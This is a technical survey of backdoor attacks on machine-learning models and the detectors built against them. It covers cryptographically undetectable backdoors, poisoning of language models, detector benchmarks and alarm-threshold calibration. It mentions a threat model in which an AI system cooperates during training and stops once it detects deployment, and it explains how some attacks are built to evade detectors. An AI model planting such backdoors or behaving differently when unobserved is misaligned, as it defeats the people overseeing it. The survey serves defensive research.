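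These limits describe the worst case, in which the attacker picks the f and P0 that are hardest for the defender. A trained network may be much more predictable than its VC dimension suggests. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a detector that compares the given function with a random function close to it. Its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but it needs only one such comparison, and the defender can test its accuracy on the particular function received.

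The random trigger is the least realistic part of the game, since most attackers can choose their own. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because an AI system might learn to cooperate during training and stop cooperating when it detects that training is over. They acknowledge that this system's "trigger" would not be random either. They also doubt that relearning the function would help in that case, because the same kind of learning produced the problem.

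### Detectors that have to finish in time

The learning method behind the general guarantee takes exponential time. An algorithm is called efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn a class, an efficient detector can defend that class, provided q is small enough. The detector works as before but uses the faster learner.

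Learning is not always necessary. A decision tree, for instance, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives an answer at the end of each path. If all inputs are equally likely, one in 2,048 follows a given path with 11 different tests. In a tree with 100 paths, fewer than 5% of inputs can therefore follow paths that long or longer.

Suppose the attacker may alter the answers to at most 2⁻²² of inputs, or about one in 4.2 million. Every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both the original and the backdoored tree gets an altered answer, so the two paths together must contain at least 22 questions. In more than 95% of cases, the original path has at most ten questions, so the backdoored path must have at least 12. A detector that flags every path of 11 or more questions therefore wins more than 95% of the time. It needs no samples and takes about as long as running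 the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it examines how the model reached its answer. They would like to extend it to other models, but the obvious extension fails for Boolean formulas, which combine yes-or-no inputs through a series of logic gates. That extension looks for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs, but a backdoored formula can have a form in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight, so no combination is unusual.

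Efficient backdoor detection is probably impossible for general programs. The relevant theorem covers polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes roughly everything a computer can evaluate efficiently. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, which is a way to scramble programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these cryptographic assumptions, every efficient detector has some attacker against which it does not do noticeably better than guessing, even when the attacker changes the program's output on only one randomly chosen input.

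A detector with unlimited computing power would win the same game almost every time. If a million bits are enough to describe any function in the class, V is at most a million. With 100-bit inputs, one altered input is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all inputs, so the formula gives a chance of losing below about 10⁻²².

The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such programs, and Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce this particular construction. They find it more plausible that training obscures a model's workings in a looser sense. A defender who can see the training process may have enough extra information to find the trigger anyway.

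### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Inspecting a finished model without any suspicious input is harder still. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some attackers can defeat every efficient detector at this task. Their attacker trains the model for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input to reverse the model's answer.

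They define "undetectable" by comparison with an honest training procedure. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the models that the attacker produces from the models that honest training produces, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. The results depend on what the detector can see:

| Models covered | What the detector can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | The model's answers to inputs of the detector's choice | One-way functions exist |
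| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | All the weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The same | A problem called sparse PCA, which is related to finding hidden groups in random networks, is hard |

Without the key, no efficient algorithm with only query access can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key trigger the backdoor on a new input. These guarantees don't apply to someone who can read the weights.

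When the detector has full access to the weights, the results cover only two simple kinds of network, in which the hidden layer is random and fixed and only the output layer is trained. No efficient detector, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, can detect the backdoors in these networks unless it can also solve the underlying hard problems. However, these backdoors are easier to copy, because one triggered input is enough to reveal how to trigger any other. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors would survive further training, which most real networks go through after their random start.

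In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a more serious weakness, which is that the 2022 work never compared the attacker with someone who has no key. In the cosine networks, a person without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as effective as the attacker's, so the tampering is undetectable but gives the attacker no special power.

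### A test that exists but takes too long

These results are consistent with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test but not how long it takes to compute. Suppose every clean item is a 600-digit number with two large prime factors, and every backdoored item is a 600-digit number with three. No number belongs to both groups, so the total variation distance between P0 and Pb is 1. A defender who knows both distributions exactly also knows the optimal test, which is to count the prime factors, but nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for numbers of this size.

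The cosine networks present a similar problem. A detector with unlimited computing power could tell the backdoored networks from the honest ones using a modest amount of data. But Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that families of practical methods, including spectral ones, fail on closely related problems even when the data contain enough information to solve them.

A defender can therefore fail for two unrelated reasons. In the theorem of Pichler and colleagues, the defender doesn't know Pb, and more computing power wouldn't help. In the cryptographic results, the defender may know exactly how the attacker generates backdoored models and still be unable to recognise one, even with better estimates of the clean mean and covariance.

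An attacker who can only poison training data is much less able to exploit this gap. Kaneko proves that a defender can learn such an attacker's trigger rule from labelled examples. It follows that if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the network can't learn it either, and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving the attacker and the defender equal resources. With an easy secret rule, the attack's success and the defender's accuracy rose together as the number of examples grew. With a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

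The undetectable backdoors of 2022 avoid this limit because the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker avoids it by choosing the function directly. A customer who buys a finished model is therefore more exposed to cryptographic backdoors than a company that trains its own network on suspect data, though the company must still find any poisoned examples in that data.

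### When unlimited computing power doesn't help

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deep networks, in which even a detector with every weight and unlimited time can barely do better than guessing. The networks have to meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random, normally distributed numbers that compresses n input values into a smaller number, m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
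- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

If the first layer compresses n values into m, the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored networks is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is 0.1, ignoring constants. A detector facing equal numbers of honest and backdoored networks would then be wrong at least 45% of the time. The bound is nearly exact, since an efficient detector can achieve an advantage of about this order.

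This backdoor lets the attacker make a large change to any input while leaving the output almost the same, whereas the backdoors in earlier sections use a small change to switch the output. It could cause false matches in a system that compares faces, for example. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find two inputs with outputs nearly as close. The attacker's advantage, measured by how much closer the outputs are, grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

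A detector with unlimited computation fails here because honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs. It could find the pairs in any of these networks, but that wouldn't show that someone had planted them. This is an extreme form of the identification problem with natural triggers, since the main difference between an honest network and a backdoored one is whether anyone knows where the pairs are.

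Extending these results to ordinary pretrained models raises the problem of an unknown clean distribution again, this time over models instead of inputs, because there is no agreed distribution of honestly trained weights to compare a suspect model with. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) defines one by adding a calibrated amount of random noise to the weights of a single benign model. The resulting guarantee is that efficient detectors can't tell backdoored models from these noisy copies. This guarantee is convincing only if a detector should accept the noisy copies as clean.

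Bogdanov and colleagues also describe 2024 work that uses indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models. The method is far too slow for practical use, and even the honest models must contain obfuscated programs, so it covers few models that anyone would train.

Some of these attacks are easier to prevent than to detect. In the white-box results of 2022 and in the result of Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker follows the honest training procedure except when generating random numbers. A customer could supply those numbers, or have several independent servers generate them together, and require proof that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs take much more work than the training. The proofs also help only customers who specify the whole training procedure and rent the computing power,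 which excludes most people who buy a model because they lack the expertise to train one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor, because some defences don't depend on detecting one. The 2022 paper included one such defence, called smoothing, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. A change to the input that is much smaller than the noise then has little effect on the average, whatever the model. But the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger might be, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

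Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, identify another weakness in smoothing. An attacker who targets one input can corrupt the model's answers on everything near it, so averaging over nearby inputs returns the corrupted answer. Their own method queries the model on inputs that are usually far from the original one.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, as when a tax bill is a weighted sum of the entries on a form. A defender who doesn't trust the model on a suspicious form can draw two random forms that lie on a straight line with it, chosen so that each looks like an ordinary random form on its own. The model is accurate on most forms, so both answers are probably good. Extending the line through the two answers gives an answer for the suspicious form. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median, which limits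 the influence of any corrupted answers.

This method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of entries. Learning the function from scratch would require at least about as many labelled examples as there are entries. But extending a line magnifies small errors. With 100 entries, the model must be within 50 cents on most forms to guarantee that the answer is within $1,000. A similar method works for polynomials, but the errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

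Another of their methods produces a whole clean model. It applies when each input is a list of yes-or-no values and the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which is a sum of simple patterns that each carry substantial weight, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. This takes polynomial time when each pattern involves at most about log n of the n values, whereas the fastest known way to learn such a function from random examples alone is slower.

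Goldwasser and colleagues count a result as secure if it would be essentially the same whichever accurate model the defender started with. The attacker then has almost no influence over the result, although it may still be wrong on some inputs. The suspect model has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The defender has to assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed and that the correct labels are close to a function of the right type.

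The 2024 work reverses the assumptions of the random-trigger game. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the data distribution and the original function, but the trigger is random. In the 2024 work, the attacker can choose the exact input to target but doesn't control the data distribution or the correct labels. The 2024 assumptions are more realistic for a customer who fears an attack on one specific input, but they don't fit a road-sign classifier. Photographs of signs are nothing like uniformly random pixels, and we have no reason to expect that a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the pixels could separate stop signs from speed-limit signs.

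## Whether backdoored inputs stand apart from clean ones

Most detectors for ordinary image classifiers assume that triggered and clean inputs occupy different regions of the representation. Xian and colleagues attribute this assumption to methods that filter training data, and covariance-based detectors need it too. If the two distributions were identical, the likelihood ratio would be 1 everywhere, and even a perfect estimate of Σ couldn't help tell triggered inputs from clean ones.

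The defender's task determines which clean inputs the backdoored ones must differ from. A training-set filter compares images with the same label, so stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" must differ from genuine speed-limit signs, not just from clean stop signs.

### Why training might create a gap

A working backdoor has to move triggered inputs away from clean inputs with a different label in the network's representation. Suppose clean stop signs and stop signs with stickers shared one region of the representation, and 5% of the images there had stickers. The labels in that region would be 95% "stop" and 5% "speed limit". The network would be most accurate if it predicted "stop" for every image there, so the sticker would have no effect.

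Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved a version of this for triggers that add a constant shift. They call an attack successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered data are both at most a constant times a clean model's error on clean data. Both errors have a lower limit, which rises with the density of clean data where the triggered inputs land.

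That lower limit covers only clean inputs from outside the target class. Stickered stop signs could still lie among genuine speed-limit signs, because both have the same label. The usual training loss rewards only correct labels, so it does not directly separate the two groups. The gap that a training-set filter needs can arise as a by-product of training when different neurons respond to the sticker and the genuine sign, as Gu and colleagues observed in their road-sign network.

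### Trigger directions and the spread of clean data

Wang and colleagues also found that, for Gaussian data, a trigger of fixed length works best in the direction in which the clean data vary least. A trigger in that direction has to be longer than a constant times √(ln n) to succeed, where n is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million raises this minimum length by about 41%, because the clean model becomes more accurate and the attack has to match it. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds, which may explain why triggers that people can't see still work.

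The result is encouraging for a defender who knows Σ. A shift of length s in a direction with variance v has D = s/√v, so the most effective direction for the attack also maximizes D. Using Euclidean distance removes this advantage, and shrinkage reduces it.

The experiments only partly support this. In a two-dimensional simulation, the backdoor worked best at right angles to the line between the two class means, but that was also the low-variance direction, so either property could explain the result. On CIFAR-10, three attacks, including WaNet, changed low-variance dimensions more, relative to the spread of the data in those dimensions, than a BadNets patch did. Yet patches also work nearly every time, so an attacker doesn't need the best direction.

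Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reached the same conclusion about direction for linear classifiers with many dimensions. They also found a limit to how far an attacker should shift the poisoned training examples. They kept the trigger used after training fixed, as with a sticker of limited size, and varied only the strength α of the trigger in the training data. For squared loss, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction has the form

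Aα / (B + Cα²),

where A, B and C don't depend on α. It rises until α = √(B/C) and then falls, because a very strong training trigger is so easy to classify that a small weight is enough. Wang and colleagues concluded that longer triggers always help, but they used the same trigger in training and afterwards.

This formula also implies a minimum gap. When the trigger direction and the difference between the class means both lie along axes of the clean ellipse, the α that gives the trigger the most weight is at least 1/√φ standard deviations of the clean data, where φ is the poisoned share of the training set. That is about 4.5 standard deviations at 5% poisoning and 10 at 1%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger direction may still miss poisoned examples this far from the clean ones. With 512 activations and a false positive rate of 5%, the distance test would catch only about 15% of examples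 shifted by 4.5 standard deviations, while the optimal rule would catch more than 99%.

An attacker could accept a weaker backdoor to get a smaller gap. The formula also covers only linear models of two Gaussian classes. Flynn and colleagues also found, in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, that attack success peaked at a finite training strength and that low-variance directions worked best. But they measured those variances in the images, and a detector usually measures them in a representation that training has already changed.

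### How SCR looks for a shared shift

The detector of Yang and colleagues, called Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR), estimates the missing direction from the suspect training set. From each representation z, it subtracts the closest weighted average of the 30 trusted representations in the same class, c₁ to c₃₀, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. This leaves the remainder:

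r = z − (w₁c₁ + … + w₃₀c₃₀).

SCR then models the remainders in each class as a mixture of two Gaussian groups, one of them displaced by a shared shift δ. Both groups have the identity matrix as their covariance, so the log likelihood ratio is

δᵀr − ½δᵀδ,

and SCR scores images by δᵀr in the classes with an unusually strong shift. It sets the threshold from the trusted images.

SCR uses an identity covariance, so it treats the activations of the remainder as uncorrelated and equally variable. In the earlier example with two correlated activations, ignoring the covariance reduced the power from 72% to 38%. The reconstruction makes the assumption more reasonable by first removing some ordinary variation, but 30 images span only 29 directions, so any correlations in the other directions remain.

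Yang and colleagues tested each step by replacing it. Scoring images by the length of the remainder instead of by δᵀr reduced the average true positive rate from over 99% to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet. The theory predicts this kind of loss because length weights all directions equally. When they applied the score to every class, SCR detected as many poisoned images as before but also flagged 47% to 63% of clean images. In a clean class, the fitted δ follows accidental patterns in the images under inspection, so those images score higher than the trusted ones.

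### Nine detectors on the same attacks

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors on ResNet-18 networks. The tests covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of the same attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Eight of the twelve attacks give the poisoned images wrong labels, and four leave the labels correct. Methods that need clean data received 30 images per class. The table gives average true and false positive rates:

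| Detector | What it examines | Clean images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Remainders after reconstruction | Yes | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| SPECTRE | Robustly whitened representations | No | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| SAM-Beatrix | Same as Beatrix, after a different kind of training | Yes | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% |
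| Beatrix | Products of activations | Yes | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| CT | Labels that survive deliberately confusing training | Yes | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| PSBD | Shifts in predictions when parts of the network are switched off | Yes | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |
| AGPD | Gradients of activations | Yes | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% |
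| FLARE | Clusters of activations from many layers | No | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |
| SCAn | Two groups within a class | Yes | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% |

SCR caught at least 98% of the poisoned images in all 30 tests, while every other detector failed badly on at least one attack in each dataset. The averages can be misleading, though, because SCAn's include a zero for each of the 13 tests in which it picked out the wrong class or none. In the other 17, it caught 98% of the poisoned images on average, with almost no false positives.

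SPECTRE's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from one result, 32.9% for an attack called COMBAT. That figure can't be right if SPECTRE removes images only from the target class, which contains about 5% of the clean images. The decimal point may be misplaced, since 3.29% would fit the number of images that SPECTRE removed in the other tests.

When a dataset has many classes, a low false positive rate can also mean losing much of one class. Deleting the entire target class from Tiny ImageNet would remove every poisoned image with a false positive rate of about 0.5%. SCR's average rate of 0.23% amounts to about 230 clean images, nearly half of a 500-image class if they all had the target label. The harm after retraining was modest. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on the target class was 85.8% after SCR's removals, compared with 88.2% when only the poisoned images were removed. After retraining,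 the backdoor worked on 0.1% of triggered images.

### What 30 clean images per class are worth

Seven of the detectors in the comparison use clean images and two, SPECTRE and FLARE, don't, which seems to offer a simple way to judge how much clean data helps. Excluding SCR, the detectors with clean images caught an average of 72% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 55% on CIFAR-100 and 67% on Tiny ImageNet. SPECTRE matched or beat those averages on the first two datasets and came within a point on the third, while FLARE fell below all three. On these figures, clean images make little consistent difference.

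But Yang and colleagues also told SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, which helps a lot when classes are small. At 1% poisoning, the target class of Tiny ImageNet contains about 1,000 poisoned images and 500 clean ones. Someone with the same hints could delete 1,000 of these at random and catch about 667 poisoned images. Similar calculations for every test show that random deletion would catch an average of about 19% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 55% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny ImageNet. SPECTRE's 86% on CIFAR-10 is therefore a real success, but its 66% on each of the other two datasets is only slightly better than random deletion.

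SPECTRE did worse than random guessing against BadNets on Tiny ImageNet. It removed 1,000 images from a class with 500 clean and 1,000 poisoned ones, and caught 50.8% of the poisoned images. Random removal would catch about 67%, and the lowest possible result is 50%, because at most 500 of the removed images can be clean. SPECTRE must therefore have ranked nearly every clean image as more suspicious than the poisoned images it kept, which can happen when most of a class is poisoned.

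A few trusted images can prevent this mistake by showing which group is clean. In nine of the 30 tests, poisoned images outnumbered clean ones in the target class. SCR caught at least 99.4% of the poisoned images in each of those nine tests, while SPECTRE beat random deletion by more than two percentage points in only one.

Without clean images or hints, FLARE caught at least 88% of the poisoned images in 13 tests and at most 7% in the other 17. Against SSBA on CIFAR-10, it flagged half of the clean images and under 1% of the poisoned ones. These results fit a method that divides the data into two groups and sometimes labels the wrong one poisoned, although the failures could also have other causes. If mislabeling is the cause, even a small clean sample might help FLARE considerably.

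How a detector uses the clean images matters at least as much as having them. Yang and colleagues kept the rest of SCR the same and changed only how it reconstructs an image from the 30 references:

| Reconstruction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to each image | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Average of the five nearest references | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
| Average of all references | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
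| Nearest reference only | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, detection rates ranged from zero to nearly 100% across methods given the same 6,000 trusted images. Varying the number of trusted images within one method is a fairer test of their value. SCR's detection rate rose as the number increased from three per class and levelled off at around 30 per class, after which more images mainly reduced false alarms.

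Xian and colleagues made a similar comparison on the road signs of GTSRB. Their shrinkage detector, which used 1,000 clean images, had an AUROC of 0.99 against SSBA, while SPECTRE had 0.56. Against BadNets, the scores were much closer, at 0.99 and 0.96. But SPECTRE is designed to filter a training set and the shrinkage detector to check new inputs, so here too the difference can't be credited to the clean images alone.

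### Attacks meant to close the gap

Xian and colleagues also tested their detector on GTSRB against LIRA, a published attack, and M-attack, which they designed against their own method. Both attacks aim to make clean and triggered representations harder to tell apart. The AUROC fell from 0.99 on BadNets and SSBA to 0.86 on LIRA and 0.82 on M-attack, because the score measures distance from the clean data and these attacks reduce that distance.

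This "slight performance dip", as they call it, would matter a lot in practice. If the scores for clean and triggered signs followed bell curves with equal spread, the share of triggered signs caught at a 5% false positive rate would fall from about 95% to 45% for LIRA and 36% for M-attack. Two other detectors, FREQ and SCALEUP, did worse on both attacks, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.80. The shrinkage detector had even lower AUROCs on GTSRB against TaCT and SIG. Neither attack targets it specifically, so an attack doesn't have to be tailored to a detector to evade it.

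The comparison by Yang and colleagues included two attacks that make poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones, Adap-Blend and TaCT. Averaging each detector's true positive rate over the three datasets, and setting these two attacks beside BadNets and Blended, gives:

| Detector | BadNets and Blended | Adap-Blend and TaCT |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| CT | 95.5% | 76.8% |
| PSBD | 82.6% | 35.5% |
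| SCAn | 81.4% | 0% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 77.8% | 59.9% |
| Beatrix | 68.3% | 24.4% |
| SPECTRE | 66.5% | 70.4% |
| FLARE | 64.2% | 14.9% |
| AGPD | 61.5% | 80.3% |

Six of the nine detectors lost between 18 and 81 percentage points. Some of that loss may be due to the lower poisoning rates often used in the tests with Adap-Blend and TaCT. AGPD improved, but on Tiny ImageNet it flagged more than a third of the clean images in both tests. SPECTRE was again given its two hints.

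SCAn's result of zero on TaCT is surprising, because it detected TaCT almost perfectly in its designers' tests. Too little clean data probably isn't the reason. Clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough in those tests, and here SCAn had 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on the other two datasets. The versions of TaCT or the networks may have differed.

PSBD doesn't measure distances between representations, but it still fails on Adap-Blend and TaCT on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it caught more than 90% of the poisoned images from each attack, while flagging about a fifth of the clean ones. On the other two datasets it caught less than 10% of the poisoned images. SCR still found a shared shift in every test, which suggests that the two attacks hide the gap between poisoned and clean inputs from most detectors without removing it.

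## Setting an alarm threshold without clean references

Most comparisons between input detectors so far have used AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. To use a detector, however, the defender has to choose the score above which it raises an alarm. The right threshold depends on how the scores of clean items are distributed, which is also unknown.

Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.98 on each of two road-sign models, but clean signs average 500 on one and 1,000 on the other. A threshold of 600 might work well for the first model but flag nearly every clean sign on the second. Error in the estimated covariance alone can cause a shift this large. The defender therefore has to set the threshold using the scores of clean items on the model in use.

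### A threshold from clean samples

Xian and colleagues set the threshold by a method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses the ranks of past scores and doesn't assume a particular distribution. The defender scores n clean inputs and finds the threshold λ at which the share of clean scores at or below λ equals

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Without the last term, λ would be the score that a share α of the clean sample exceeds. The last term is a safety margin, because the sample may not represent clean inputs perfectly. If the scores are continuous and future clean inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, the true false positive rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds even for a score that can't distinguish backdoored inputs from clean ones, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any detection power. Xian and colleagues point out that no such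 guarantee is possible without assumptions about Pb.

With 1,000 clean inputs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the safety margin is √(3.69/2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. A defender who wants a false positive rate of at most 5% must therefore choose a threshold that only seven of the 1,000 clean scores exceed. In the Gaussian model with D = 3, this stricter threshold reduces the power of the optimal rule from 91% to about 71%. A target of 1% is smaller than the margin, so the theorem gives no guarantee, and the procedure uses the highest clean score as the threshold. The theorem would need about 18,400 clean inputs to cover that target.

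That number is due more to the method of proof than to a shortage of data. The margin allows for errors in the estimated distribution at every possible score, but a defender needs an accurate estimate only at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is the fifth-highest of 1,000 clean scores. The true false positive rate can exceed 1% only if four or fewer of the 1,000 inputs came from the top 1% of the clean distribution, where ten would be expected. The chance of that is about 3%, so 1,000 inputs are enough to guarantee a 1% rate with 95% confidence. If the threshold is the highest score, 299 inputs are enough. For a target of 5%, the same calculation allows 38 clean scores above the threshold instead of seven, and the power at D = 3 is about 89%.

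The inputs used to set the threshold must be separate from the ones used to fit the mean and covariance. If the defender sets aside 300 of the 1,000 inputs for the threshold, the margin in Xian and colleagues' formula rises to 7.8 points, and the formula can no longer guarantee even a 5% false-alarm rate.

### When the reference sample contains triggered inputs

A defender without a trusted sample might calibrate on recent pictures from the car's camera, or on part of a suspect training set. Suppose 2% of these pictures carry the trigger and they have the highest scores. A threshold that flags the top 5% of the sample flags all the triggered pictures, plus clean pictures that make up 3% of the sample. Since 98% of the sample is clean, the actual false positive rate is 3/98, or about 3.1%.

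Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a general version of this. If the reference sample has n₀ clean items and n₁ outliers, the false positive rate is at most

α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the average share of the outliers that score at or below the threshold. With 980 clean pictures, 20 triggered ones and F = 0, the limit is 3.1%. If all the triggered pictures have low scores instead, F is 1 and the limit is 5.1%. A little contamination can therefore lower the false positive rate a lot but hardly raise it, provided that the defender fitted the score on separate data.

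Physicists have the same problem when they look for new particles, because some of the signal can leak into the data they use to represent the background. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) likewise concludes that such leaks reduce power without invalidating the error control. It lists three exceptions: adversarial contamination, outliers with low scores, and contamination of the data used to train the score. The last is the most worrying for backdoor detection, since poisoned samples in the covariance estimate make triggered inputs look ordinary.

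The lost power can be large. The table shows what happens to the optimal rule with D = 3 when the defender flags the top 5% of a large reference sample:

| Triggered share of the reference sample | True false positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 91% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 88% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 77% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 25% |

Once the triggered share passes 5%, the threshold falls mostly among the scores of triggered inputs, and the detector catches only the highest-scoring ones. If every triggered input gets the same top score, as can happen when a score has a maximum, a triggered share of 5% puts the threshold at that maximum. No new input can then exceed the threshold, so the detector flags nothing new.

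Bashari and colleagues measured the loss of power on image representations from a ResNet-18. The normal images came from CIFAR-10 and the outliers from six other datasets, such as handwritten digits and textures. When the target false positive rate was 1% and 5% of the reference sample was contaminated, the actual rate was 0.4%. A clean reference sample would have almost doubled the power.

Deleting the highest scores from the reference sample to remove outliers can also remove clean images. When Bashari and colleagues deleted exactly as many images as there were outliers, the false positive rate rose to 3.6%, against a target of 1%. When they instead had someone label the 50 highest-scoring images and deleted only the confirmed outliers, the false positive rate was 0.8% and the power was 79% higher than without cleaning. Labelling 50 random images and calibrating on the clean ones detected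 nothing, because 50 images are too few to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

The outliers Bashari and colleagues used were ordinary images from other datasets, which a person can recognise at a glance. Someone checking images for a faint blended trigger may miss it and label them all clean. An attacker may also have planted the triggered images, whereas Bashari and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody designed the outliers to defeat the detector.

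A defender with a small trusted sample could first check whether a larger reference set is clean enough. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) describes a test of whether the contaminated share exceeds a chosen level. Each item in the larger set gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of trusted items that score at least as high. Clean items have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should be above 0.5. If only 400 of 1,000 items are above 0.5, about 800 are probably clean and 200 contaminated. The test would miss triggered inputs with ordinary scores, and it still needs some clean data.

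### Using the model's other classes as the reference

A defender who inspects a finished model scores each class or the whole model instead of individual inputs. Clean models for the same task would make a good reference, but a customer rarely has any. Many detectors therefore compare the suspect model's classes with one another, on the assumption that the attacker targeted only one or a few.

With ten classes, the reference sample is very small. One of the ten always has the most suspicious score, so a detector that uses only ranks can't produce a p-value below 10%. A stricter threshold requires an assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

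After its trigger search, Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small masks using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. It multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation of a normal distribution. Each mask's anomaly index is the distance of its size from the median, divided by this scaled MAD. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and has an index above 2. If the median size is 100 and the MAD is 10, it flags classes whose masks are smaller than about 70.

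Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. This confuses the probability that a flagged value is an outlier with the probability that an ordinary value is not flagged. Under a normal distribution, about 5% of ordinary values have an index above 2, and about 2.3% are that far out on the low side. We can't calculate how likely a flagged value is to be a real outlier without knowing how common outliers are.

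The rule also tests every class, and each test has this 2.3% chance of a false flag. If mask sizes are normal and independent, the chance that a clean model with ten classes has at least one flagged is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. For 43 classes it is 63%, and for 200 classes 99%. The rate for ten classes would probably be higher than 21%, because a MAD computed from so few values tends to be too small.

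Real mask sizes don't follow this statistical model closely. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 classes in the 1,283-class face model, close to the 29 expected by chance, but it flagged none in the clean version of that model. Mask sizes can't be negative, so if they vary enough relative to their median, no mask below the median can have an index above 2. The false positive rate therefore depends on a distribution that the defender hasn't measured.

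Wang and colleagues tested only five different clean models, which is too few to show whether the false positive rate is low. A detector with a false positive rate of 45% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

### A null distribution for the largest margin

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) compares classes by a different statistic, the largest margin that any input can produce, and takes the number of classes into account. As before, the margin is a class's output minus the highest output of any other class. For each class, MM-BD searches for the largest margin by starting from 30 images of random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the margin. The search needs no clean pictures and makes no assumption about the form of the trigger.

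A linear model shows why the target class might have an unusually large margin. Suppose training makes the labeled class score at least τ higher than every other class on every training image. A clean stop sign x then scores at least τ higher for "stop" than for "speed limit". After the attacker adds the trigger t and changes the label, x + t scores at least τ higher for "speed limit", so the trigger must shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ. The corresponding claim for deep networks is a hypothesis. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to the trigger because the same pattern appears in many training images, whereas natural features vary.

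MM-BD then sets aside the largest of the K margins and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the rest. If H is the fitted cumulative distribution and r is the largest margin, the p-value is

1 − H(r)^(K − 1).

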